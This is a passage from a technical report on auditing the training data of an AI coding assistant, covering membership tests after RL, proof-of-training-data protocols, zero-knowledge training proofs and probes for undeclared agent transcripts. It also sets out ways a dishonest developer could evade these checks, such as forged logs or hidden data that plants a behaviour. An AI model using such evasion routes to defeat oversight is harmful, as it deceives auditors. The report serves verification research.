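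The choice of test can't fully explain the difference in results, because plain loss reached AUCs between 0.70 and 0.93 on the fully fine-tuned models that Lu and colleagues tested. Dataset size is another likely reason. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models on 10,000 short records, while a single collection in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data has more than 64,000. OLMo 2 also went through preference tuning and RL after supervised fine-tuning, which may have overwritten part of the trace. The small experiments tested each model before any further training. They also used different models and kinds of text, so these results can't show how much each difference contributes.

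An auditor can remove at least one of these obstacles by getting the right reference model. If the company built its coding assistant on a public base model, the auditor can download that model. If the company did its own pre-training, it would have to hand over the checkpoint from just before post-training. A substitute works less well. When Ilić and colleagues replaced the base model with a smaller GPT-2 relative, the AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.789.

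The comparison also covers only training after the checkpoint. If the company used the same agent transcripts in mid-training, the base model has already learned from them, and the difference between the two models will be smaller. A dishonest company could exploit this by giving the auditor a later checkpoint than requested.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves a different trace

Supervised fine-tuning and RL have different objectives:

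- supervised fine-tuning: maximize log p(response | prompt), where the response comes from the dataset;
- RL: maximize the expected reward of an attempt, where the model itself writes the attempt.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two pass the tests. GRPO, a common RL method, makes the two successful attempts more probable and the six failures less probable. If all eight pass, each attempt has the average reward, so the model learns nothing from the reward and that round of training leaves almost no trace of the task.

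In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at a problem. An auditor's records, such as the problem and its reference solution, may therefore contain no text that training made more probable. The attempts do contain such text, but they exist only in the company's files, if it kept them. Even with the attempts, an auditor might find only a faint trace of training, because the model wrote them by choosing tokens to which it already assigned high probability. By the reasoning of Ilić and colleagues, training has less room to raise the probability of such tokens. Their experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, so extending this reasoning to reinforcement learning is an inference.

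### Self-Critique

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look for a side effect of RL instead. RL tends to narrow a model's behaviour, so that it keeps returning to a line of reasoning that earned a reward. If the model practised on a problem, it should find it harder to solve that problem in a different way. Their test, Self-Critique, works as follows:

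1. The tester gives the model the problem and has it write its most probable answer, without random choices.
2. The tester computes the entropy at each token of the answer. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely.
3. The tester shows the model its first answer, tells it to solve the problem differently, and computes the entropies of the new answer.
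4. The tester measures how similar the two sequences of entropies are. A high similarity suggests that the model trained on the problem.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two entropy sequences, multiplied by the length of the shorter answer divided by that of the longer one. Suppose the first answer has four tokens with entropies 0, 2, 0 and 1. If the second answer has entropies 0, 2, 0 and 2, the model is uncertain at the same positions and the similarity is 0.95. If the second answer has five tokens with entropies 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the cosine is 0.4 and the length ratio is 4/5, so the similarity is 0.32.

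Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA to test the method. They trained models with RL on some problems from each of four sources and held out others. AIME is an American mathematics competition, Knights and Knaves puzzles involve working out who is lying, and SAT problems here are logic puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all hold. The table compares Self-Critique's AUCs with those of plain loss computed on the model's answers.

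| Data | Qwen2.5-7B, Self-Critique | Qwen2.5-7B, loss | DeepSeek-Math-7B, Self-Critique | DeepSeek-Math-7B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SAT | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique did better than plain loss every time, but the signal is modest and the AIME results are imprecise. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the researchers compared 15 they had used in training with 15 they had not. With so few problems, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. Another entropy-based test from the same paper did better than Self-Critique in two of the eight comparisons, including the SAT problems with the Qwen model, where its AUC was 0.77. The choice of RL method made little difference. For a smaller Qwen model and the Knights and Knaves puzzles,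 Self-Critique's AUC was 0.60 or 0.61 under each of three methods.

Earlier training on the same problems can interfere with the test. Tao and colleagues also trained a model with RL on half of the GSM8K test problems, many of which probably appear in its pre-training data. Self-Critique did much better when they kept only the problems that showed the least sign of earlier training, while plain loss stayed near chance. This supports the suspicion that OLMo-Detect's AUC of 0.90 for GSM8K in RL came largely from mid-training.

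### LaRA

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, for the text it has read. An auditor who has the model's weights can also examine these representations. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they behave unusually for problems used in RL.

They rewrite a problem in several ways and then blank out the important details, such as the numbers in a mathematics question. At every layer, they take three measurements:

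- how far the representation moves when the details disappear, relative to the same change in the rewritten problems;
- how closely the direction of that movement matches the average direction for the rewritten problems;
- how much the representation varies when they rephrase the blanked problem, again relative to the rewritten ones.

Problems used in training tended to move further and vary less under rephrasing. The researchers scaled the measurements against those for problems known not to have been used in training, then averaged them over all layers into one score.

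LaRA was tested on three published models that other developers had trained with RL. For LIMR, it had an AUC of 0.80 and detected 46% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. For EURUS, combining LaRA with Self-Critique gave the best result, with an AUC of 0.73 and 31% of members detected.

These figures may be too high. For each model, Gwak and colleagues compared 30 problems from its RL data with 30 from AIME 2026. The two groups come from different sources and dates, a kind of mismatch that also inflated earlier results on pre-training data. Comparing each problem with rewritten versions of itself should remove some, but perhaps not all, of the difference. The detection rates are also imprecise. Since 5% of 30 is 1.5, the threshold depends on the one or two AIME problems with the highest scores. A random split of one collection, as in RL-MIA, would give a fairer comparison.

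### Agent transcripts

Membership tests on agent transcripts would give the most direct evidence for the coding assistant. Ilić and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues instead used other kinds of text, including news, code and medical answers, while Tao and colleagues and Gwak and colleagues used mathematics and logic problems. The expectations below are therefore inferences from how training and the tests work.

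Developers probably leave much of each agent transcript out of the loss. Lu and colleagues describe computing the loss only on the response, not the input, as common practice in supervised fine-tuning. Researchers call this loss masking. Tool results are input too, because the model has to react to a web page or an error message but not write it. If a developer masks tool results, training never directly makes them more probable. They are likely to contain the most distinctive text, such as file names and error messages, so masking would leave out of the loss the text that could best identify a particular transcript.

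Masking can also weaken a test that scores the whole transcript. Suppose the model wrote 2,000 of a transcript's 10,000 tokens, and training lowered the average loss on those 2,000 by 0.05. If the loss on the tool results didn't change, the average loss over the whole transcript fell by only 0.01. The auditor can avoid this by scoring the model's own steps separately, which requires knowing where each step begins and ends.

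A transcript's length could make it easier or harder to detect. A longer transcript has more tokens that can carry a trace, and the tests in earlier sections did better on longer records. But the members that Ilić and colleagues' test missed averaged 430 tokens, compared with 354 for all members. Agent transcripts can be far longer than either, and developers may cut them into pieces or drop the oldest steps before training.

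Repeated formats are a more serious problem for tests of single transcripts. Tool calls use the same field names and punctuation thousands of times, so fine-tuning should make them much easier to predict in every transcript with that format, including transcripts the developer didn't train on. Chen and colleagues found this pattern for terms that were common throughout their dataset. An auditor might see a large fall in loss on a candidate transcript even though training on that transcript caused only a small part of the fall.

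The strength of the trace also depends on where the transcripts came from. Many developers have a model attempt tasks, keep the successful attempts and fine-tune on them. If the developer used its own assistant for this, the model already assigned high probability to most of the steps, so the trace may be as faint as in RL. Transcripts from a person or a different model should contain more low-probability steps and so leave a stronger trace.

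If the transcripts came from RL, the auditor probably has only the tasks. The auditor could in principle run Self-Critique on those, but an agent's second attempt also depends on what its tools return. The auditor would have to reset the tools to the same state before each attempt and compare only the tokens the model wrote. It is unclear how well a test designed for single written answers would work after dozens of tool calls.

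An auditor could replace much of this guesswork with an experiment. The auditor would fine-tune a comparable open model on a random half of a public collection of agent transcripts, mixed with several hundred thousand ordinary coding examples. Running the tests on both halves after fine-tuning, and again after preference tuning and RL, would show how much of the trace remains after each stage. Repeating the experiment with and without loss masking, with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and with transcripts from the model itself and from another model would show the tests' power under each set of conditions.

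## Proof-of-training-data: checking checkpoints against a committed dataset

An auditor who has only the coding assistant's released weights must look for traces of the training data that later training may have overwritten. In the proof-of-training-data protocol, the company also hands over its training record, which contains the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The auditor can then test each file at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, when the trace should be strongest.

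### The definition and its origin

For a model that a developer trained on a dataset D*, Choi and colleagues define proof-of-training-data by two conditions:

- if the developer truthfully reports D*, the verifier accepts with high probability;
- if the developer reports any other dataset D, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever feasible computation the developer does to make the false report look right.

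The second condition applies whether D lists too many records or too few, so the definition requires both inclusion and exclusivity. Choi and colleagues' protocol is a set of heuristic checks that does not fully meet this definition. Any check that takes much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one by a few records. Choi and colleagues aim to catch differences that affect a substantial share of the data. They also assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to go undetected, so even an imperfect check can deter lying.

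The protocol builds on proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who trained a model. The owner saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier re-runs the training between a few of them and checks whether the results match. *SciCheck* (2026), which proposes its own system for verifying training, notes that other researchers later constructed logs that passed this check with less computation than honest training requires.

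Proof-of-learning only has to stop people who want to spend less on computing than the model's real owner did. A company that wants to hide some of its training data may be willing to spend more. The company also did train the model, so the auditor needs to know which data it used, not just that it did the work.

### Deriving the order from the data

Without rules about how training starts, a false training record could simply give the final weights as the starting weights and claim that no training was necessary. The protocol therefore makes the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the data itself:

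1. The developer hashes every record, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result. This gives the seed: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r), where H is the hash function and ∘ joins strings.
2. A public program turns the seed into the model's initial weights, W₀.
3. Another public program turns the seed into a shuffled order for the records.
4. The developer keeps the last records in this order out of training. They form the held-out set.
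5. The developer trains on the other records in order and saves a checkpoint after each segment, giving W₁, W₂ and so on up to the final weights.

Suppose the coding assistant's declared dataset has a million files. The company holds out the last 10,000 in the shuffled order and trains on the other 990,000 in 18 segments of 55,000 files. The auditor can repeat the first four steps and check that the initial weights, the order and the held-out files match the company's report, so the company can't choose the held-out files itself.

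Changing one character in one file changes the seed, which changes the initial weights and the entire order of the training data. A company that trained on one dataset and then wanted to declare another would need the new dataset to produce the order it had already used. For a large dataset, the company has no better way to find one than trial and error.

The number r lets an honest company train the same model several times with different seeds. It has 32 bits, so a company could try about 4.3 billion values, and changing a comma in the dataset would give it another 4.3 billion to try. The auditor should therefore require a very small p-value, as with the order test on final weights.

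Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that a different dataset would not lead to the same final weights. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change how a neural network behaves. Ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and real layers have thousands of units. Training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of these equivalent arrangements, so it is very unlikely to end near one particular set of weights. The argument fails for simple linear models, where every start leads to the same result, and it's unclear exactly which networks it covers.

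If the company trains in stages and doesn't have all the data at the beginning, it can derive a new seed for each dataset. This works only if each dataset is large enough that nobody could try all its possible orders.

### Memorization and its jump

For a record d and a checkpoint W, the protocol uses the measure of memorization from the first section:

M(d, W) = average loss on the held-out records − loss on d

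The auditor computes the change in M over segment i, M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁), which cancels most of the effect of how predictable the record is.

Suppose that before the segment, the average held-out loss is 1.20 and a file's loss is 1.05, so M is 0.15. After the segment, the held-out loss is 1.19 and the file's loss is 0.99, so M is 0.20, a jump of 0.05.

Choi and colleagues found that the average M of a segment's records was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that segment, then fell gradually as the model trained on other data. The pattern disappeared when they repeated the analysis with a random data order in place of the real one.

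### The order test

The order test checks whether the jumps fit the declared order. For each segment, the auditor works as follows:

1. The auditor draws a small random sample from the whole training set and finds the median jump between the checkpoints before and after the segment.
2. The auditor draws a second sample from the records that the company says it used in the segment.
3. The auditor counts how many records in the second sample have a jump above the median.

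If the declared order is unrelated to the real training, each record in the second sample has a 50% chance of being above the median, like a coin toss. Suppose 120 of 200 records are above it. The probability of at least 120 heads in 200 fair tosses is about 0.003, so the declared order explains the checkpoints better than a random order would.

A p-value of 0.003 is weak evidence when the company could have tried billions of seeds, but the auditor can combine the segments. If all 18 segments give the same result, 2,160 of 3,600 records are above the median, and the combined p-value is about 10⁻³³.

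This test needs checkpoints as well as the final weights, unlike the order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues. It shows which segment a record belongs to but not its position inside the segment, so the company has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

### An upper bound on skipped data

A company could pass the order test after training on only half of each segment, because the half it used would still push the count above the median. So Choi and colleagues also estimate how much of a segment the company could have skipped.

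The auditor finds the jump that separates the lowest 10% of held-out records from the rest. By construction, the share of held-out records below this cut-off is 0.10. Records that the company trained on usually have larger jumps, so suppose that only 0.02 of them fall below it. If the company skipped a share κ of the segment, the skipped records behave like held-out ones, and the share of the whole segment below the cut-off is

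(1 − κ) × 0.02 + κ × 0.10

The auditor divides the share below the cut-off by 0.10 to get λ. If the company skipped half the segment, that share is 0.06 and λ is 0.6.

| Share of the segment skipped (κ) | Share below the cut-off | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.060 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.096 | 0.96 |

In every row, λ is at least as large as κ, because some of the records the company used also fall below the cut-off. A λ of 0.6 therefore means the company skipped at most about 60% of the segment. A high value is a reason to investigate, while a low value is evidence that the company used nearly all the declared records.

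In an appendix, Choi and colleagues derive this result by assuming that the company skipped records at random and that skipping them did not change the cut-off. If only the second assumption is wrong, λ is still an upper bound. If the company skipped a particular kind of file, such as everything in one programming language, those files might not behave like the average held-out file. The auditor could reduce this problem by calculating λ separately for each kind of file.

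Small samples also make λ unreliable. With 550 files from a segment of 55,000, the auditor would expect 11 below the cut-off if the company used the whole segment and about 13 if it skipped 5%. Chance typically moves the count by about three. A clearer trace or a larger sample would make the two cases easier to distinguish.

### The full set of checks

The auditor first confirms that the last checkpoint matches the released weights and that the first matches the seed. For every segment, the auditor then runs the order test, computes λ, and checks that the average held-out loss changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. The auditor also measures how far the weights moved during the segment and compares this with neighbouring segments. Finally, the auditor selects for re-running any segment that looks wrong, along with some chosen at random.

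To re-run a segment, the auditor starts from the checkpoint before it and trains on the declared data with the declared settings. Small rounding differences between chips mean that two honest runs rarely end at exactly the same weights. If Ŵᵢ is the re-run checkpoint and ‖A − B‖ is the distance between two sets of weights, the error is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Suppose the company's weights and the auditor's weights both moved 10 units during the segment and ended 0.5 units apart. The error is 0.5 / 10, or 0.05. The segment passes if honest repeats of the training usually differ by about that much, but an error of 0.4 would suggest that the company had trained on something else or used different settings.

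Apart from re-running segments, the checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. For each segment, the auditor computes the loss on 1% of its records at two checkpoints, and on samples of the same size from the held-out set and the rest of the training data. That makes four losses for every hundred training records, and computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the record. Re-running two of 18 segments, for example, would add another 11% of the original run.

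### Experiments on skipped data and false checkpoints

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, which was just under one epoch. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided training into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each.

The experiments simulated skipped data by leaving out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared records, then computed λ from a 1% sample, repeating this with 20 random seeds. λ was close to zero when no data was skipped, and it consistently separated honest segments from those with even a small share missing. It was an imperfect upper bound, since it sometimes fell below the true share skipped.

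They also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, all smaller than the Pythia model that apparently doesn't match its declared dataset. When nothing was missing, λ was again close to zero for the two larger models, but it was too high to be useful for the smallest. With the 1-billion-parameter model, λ was only about 0.05 for honest training even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints, so a company wouldn't need to save checkpoints very often for this test.

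Two other experiments used false checkpoints. In the first, the checkpoints after the ninth came from a different training run. The verifier saw an unusually large change in the weights at the switch. The later checkpoints also showed no memorization of the segments from before the switch, whereas checkpoints from an honest training run would still have shown slight memorization of them.

In the second, some checkpoints did not come from training. The held-out loss looked smooth, so checking it alone would have missed the problem. But memorization of the records declared for those segments did not peak at the matching checkpoint, and a 1% sample was enough to see this. The result was the same for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

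### Undeclared data in a segment

The most relevant experiment for the coding assistant is the one in which the developer trained on extra data and didn't report it. Choi and colleagues altered a single GPT-2 segment, the first, tenth or eighteenth. In some runs they added 50% more web text from the same collection, and in others they added 5% more data from a different source, code from GitHub. They repeated each experiment with four random seeds.

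The memorization test, run on 1% of the declared records, found no difference between the altered and honest segments. The model had still trained on every declared record, so those records showed the usual jumps. The verifier had no copy of the extra records, so it couldn't compute a loss on them.

The other two checks did show a difference. The weights changed more during an altered segment than during its neighbours, producing a spike in the plot of weight changes. When the researchers re-ran the altered segments with only the declared data, the resulting weights were further from the reported checkpoint than the weights from repeated honest runs were from each other.

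A test on the smallest Pythia model, with about 3% more text added to one of its 143 training segments, gave a similar result. Re-running the training exposed the addition, but the spike in weight changes was visible only when the segment came from the middle of training.

The first version of the paper concluded that re-running a segment could detect even small additions. The published version claims only that the weights move further if the extra data is substantial or comes from a different source. The more cautious claim fits the experiments better, since they tested only three amounts of extra data.

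In the GPT-2 experiment, 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens. If a company trained on 10 trillion tokens and saved 100 checkpoints, each segment would have 100 billion tokens, and 5% of one would be 5 billion. A few hundred million undeclared tokens would make up well under 1% of a segment and might be too few to notice. Saving checkpoints more often would make such an addition easier to detect because each segment would be smaller.

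To recognize an unusual weight change, the auditor needs normal ones to compare it with. If the company added data to every segment, all the weight changes would be larger and none would stand out. The protocol therefore includes randomly chosen segments, because re-running even a few should expose an addition that affects them all. The company could instead remove as much declared data as it added to keep the weight changes normal, but then λ should rise.

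The harder case is a modest addition to a few segments that leaves the weight changes looking normal. The auditor then has to find the altered segments by chance. Suppose the company altered 5 of 100 segments and the auditor re-runs 10. The probability of missing all five is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

so the chance of re-running at least one altered segment is about 42%. To raise it to 95%, the auditor would have to re-run 45 segments, nearly half the original training. If the company altered 20 segments instead of five, re-running ten would give a 90% chance. Even then, the auditor has to recognize the altered segment after re-running it, and a small addition might not change the weights by more than the normal variation between honest runs.

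### Limits of the protocol

Choi and colleagues say their protocol can't detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted books or the records needed to plant a hidden behaviour. It also can't detect small direct changes to the weights. They tested each kind of false report separately, so a company that combined several might escape checks that would catch each one alone. A company might also hide extra data by misreporting its training settings. If it secretly lowered the learning rate in the segment with that data, the weights might move a normal distance.

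Memorization is weaker near the end of training, when developers usually lower the learning rate. In the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, the jumps of used and held-out records overlapped almost completely, but they were still clearly different in the 1-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging for larger models, although a much larger one might behave differently.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training. Applying it is harder if the company fine-tuned another developer's base model to make its coding assistant, because the starting weights can't come from a random seed. The auditor could check them against the published base model, but the result would cover only the company's own training.

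Another obstacle is confidentiality, because the auditor needs the company's data, code and checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement between countries, with a mutually trusted data centre re-running parts of the training. It also suggests that chips could occasionally save signed copies or hashes of the weights they hold, so that verifiers wouldn't rely entirely on the developer's own checkpoints. It estimates that this would take one to five years to develop.

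The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce a segment, which could be expensive if the company trained on thousands of specialized chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the company could instead re-run a suspicious segment itself and save more checkpoints inside it. The auditor would then apply the same tests to these shorter segments, and repeat this until the segments were short enough that the auditor could afford to re-run one.

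*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a broad survey of the field, lists several of these limits. It calls for more research on how strong the existing methods are and on how to verify that a developer did not use a given dataset.

### A later test and an alternative

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the protocol's detection rates with those of their own system. They replaced, added or removed sequences in the data of training runs and found that Choi and colleagues' method could not reliably detect additions. They describe the method as a statistical check, so the comparison probably didn't include re-running segments. If so, the result confirms what the original experiments showed about the memorization test, but it isn't evidence against the full protocol.

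Their own system doesn't look for memorization. It logs every update to the weights while training is running:

1. Before an update, the system records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records a fingerprint of the new weights.
3. It links the entries into a signed chain, in which each update has to start from the weights that the previous one produced.
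4. It repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and checks that the declared training step gives the logged result.

The fingerprint combines each block of weights into a much smaller set of numbers and hashes those numbers, because storing all the weights after every update would take far too much space. Liu and Sharma prove that only a change to many weights at once can leave the fingerprint the same.

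Checking single updates is much more efficient than re-running long segments. Suppose training takes 18,000 updates and the company alters 5% of them, or 900. If the system re-runs each update with 1% probability, and re-running an altered update always exposes it, the chance of missing all 900 is 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,500. In the earlier example, the company also altered 5% of the training, but an auditor who re-ran 10% of it missed the alteration 58% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the company puts all its undeclared data into a few updates. With ten altered updates, the system would catch the company about 10% of the time.

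Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Checking 1% of updates was almost certain to detect data replaced, added or removed in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. With the system, training the largest model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. An auditor who has the declared dataset can compare it with the hashes in the log, and a batch that matches nothing in the dataset would reveal undeclared data.

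However, the company controls the computers that produce the log. A small, deliberately obscured program signs the entries, and Liu and Sharma assume that the company can't copy, change or imitate this program. A company with enough skill and motivation might be able to, and could then forge a log. A cryptographic proof could replace the program, but they chose the obscured program because it is faster.

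### Full re-execution

The most direct check is to repeat the whole training run. This would reveal undeclared data without a memorization test, since training on the declared data alone would produce different weights. But Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

The rounding differences between runs would also accumulate over a full run, so even an honest company's final weights wouldn't match exactly. Developers can avoid this by forcing the chips to do every calculation in the same order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that this adds an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% when training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. Some ways of splitting a larger model across chips are much harder to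 make exactly repeatable.

Exact repetition would also help an auditor who re-runs only a few segments. If honest runs always gave identical weights, the auditor wouldn't need to allow for any error, and even one undeclared record in a re-run segment would show up as a mismatch. The auditor would be no more likely to choose a segment that contains such a record.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

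A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. For training, the developer publishes cryptographic commitments to the dataset and the weights, then proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the data or the weights. Such a proof would remove the need for a trusted auditor and wouldn't depend on memorization.

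*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how this could work for fine-tuning. The developer commits to the dataset and the starting weights, and a shared seed can determine which records go into each batch. For every step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the calculation was correct. Each proof starts from the weights from the previous step, and the developer combines the proofs into a single short one. This final proof would establish that fine-tuning used only the declared data, because undeclared data could not enter any step unnoticed.

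The auditor would still have to know what the committed dataset contains. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which lets an auditor ask questions about hidden data. The developer first proves that the committed data produced the model. The auditor can later choose a function, and the developer has to prove the function's result on that data. For the coding assistant, the function could count records formatted as tool calls.

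Sharma's (2026) master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, combines a proof of training with a check of each record against an authorized list. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects that another company trained a model on the bank's customer records. The method takes about 3 seconds per training step, but only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models. It also does not yet prove that the training proof and the list check use the same data.

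The main problem is overhead. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects overhead figures for several earlier systems. The table combines some of these with figures for zkDL from Liu and Sharma and for VeriLoRA from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

| System | What the developer proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment |
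| ZkAudit | One training step of an image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image model | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million | Under a second |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step of a language model | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |

The systems use different hardware and methods, so the times are only roughly comparable. At Kaizen's speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, even if GPT-2 were as small as Kaizen's image model. zkDL is much faster, but if its proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving each training step of a model with 100 billion parameters could take nearly three hours.

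Proving fine-tuning is closer to practical. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a run of 2,000 steps would take about six days on one data-centre chip, although larger batches would take longer. The proof would cover only the fine-tuning, so a company could still have put undeclared data into the base model.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove only the finished model's loss on a text. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text. From measurements of the separate operations, the researchers estimate that a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't show which data the developer used, but it would let an auditor run loss-based membership tests on a model whose weights the developer keeps secret.

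Existing proofs of training are still far too slow for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that a proof would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving one day of training would take the same computers nearly 1,400 years. Existing systems also replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model.

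Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper design, in which the company commits to its data, starting weights and model architecture before training and publishes hashes of intermediate results during it. Separate devices record the traffic between the company's computers to prevent it from faking a training run. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the company proves only those. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the cost of the proofs. They expect a working prototype of the full system, which nobody has built yet, to take about three years. The first version would cover only the pre-training of models that use all their parameters for every token, and would leave out reinforcement learning.

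## Whether memorization can reveal agent data that nobody declared

An auditor who can't afford to re-run or prove the company's whole training run must rely mostly on memorization tests. These work only on text the auditor already has, which is a serious problem if the company hid some of its data. The auditor of the coding assistant can test every declared file but doesn't have the agent transcripts that the company may have left out.

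### Why inclusion tests can't establish exclusivity

Suppose two companies declare the same dataset, D. The first trains only on D, while the second trains on D and on private agent transcripts, U. Both models pass an inclusion test because both were trained on all of D. Training on U may have slightly weakened the second model's memorization of D, but a lower learning rate would have the same effect, so the auditor couldn't treat weaker memorization as a sign of hidden data.

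Testing more declared files strengthens the evidence that the model was trained on them, but provides no information about whether it was also trained on undeclared data. The auditor has a list of declared files to check, but exclusivity, the claim that the model was trained on nothing else, covers every text that isn't on that list. A clear trace of one undeclared record would refute exclusivity. Negative results support it only to the extent that the tested records resemble what the company might have hidden.

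The training-order test can't rule out hidden fine-tuning either, because it can usually still detect the original order after fine-tuning. The coding assistant would probably pass whether the company released it straight after the declared training or first fine-tuned it on agent transcripts, so a pass would be little evidence that no fine-tuning took place.

To find undeclared data, the auditor could guess what the company used, try to get the model to reproduce it, or look for its wider effect on the model's predictions.

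### Probing with suspected agent data

A company that wanted to train an agent quickly might use transcripts that others have published. *MemGym* (2026) describes SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 Python programming tasks that comes with software for running and testing solutions and with transcripts of agents at work. An auditor can download such transcripts and run membership tests on them.

Researchers have shown that leading models recall material from a related source, SWE-bench. The benchmark consists of bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers have checked.

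In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified. The last column excludes bug reports that mentioned a file path or an import statement.

| Source of the bug reports | o3's accuracy | Without reports that gave hints |
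|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer reports from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

A model could guess some file names from the reports, but that wouldn't easily explain why it did so much better on the benchmark than on newer reports from the same projects. The researchers also gave eight models the code as it stood just before each fix, and the models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

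OpenAI searched more aggressively in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns, adapting its approach between turns. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

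In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts showed the model each bug report piece by piece and judged what it could add from memory. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

None of these results shows that a developer trained on agent transcripts. The bug reports, fixes and tests are public, and OpenAI attributes the recall to open-source repositories that many developers use for training. On one task, GPT-5.2's reasoning included information from the release notes of Django, a web framework, about a parameter that the hidden tests required. The coding assistant's declared data include source code and documentation, so an auditor should expect it to recall some SWE-bench tasks even if the declaration is true.

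A model's familiarity with a project isn't evidence of agent training either. Chen, Yang and colleagues rewrote the bug reports in coding tasks and changed the projects' names, layout and code without changing how the software behaved. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, but it stayed about the same for tasks newer than the models. This suggests that the agents relied partly on familiar details, which a model could learn from the code alone.

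A better probe would use text found only in transcripts. An agent fixing a bug may make an edit and later undo it, and the undone edit usually never reaches the project's public repository. If the coding assistant predicts undone edits in published transcripts much better than those in new ones, the company probably trained on the published transcripts. For a fair comparison, the auditor could produce the new transcripts by running the same agent on the same tasks with the same settings. If the publisher kept only successful attempts, the auditor would have to do the same.

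A positive result could have an innocent explanation, because people upload transcripts to public repositories and the company might have collected some by accident along with source code. In that case the transcripts should be in the declared dataset, where the auditor can search for them. If they are missing, the exclusivity claim is probably false. A negative result applies only to the collections the auditor tested, so a company that generated its own transcripts would pass.

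### Letting the model produce candidates

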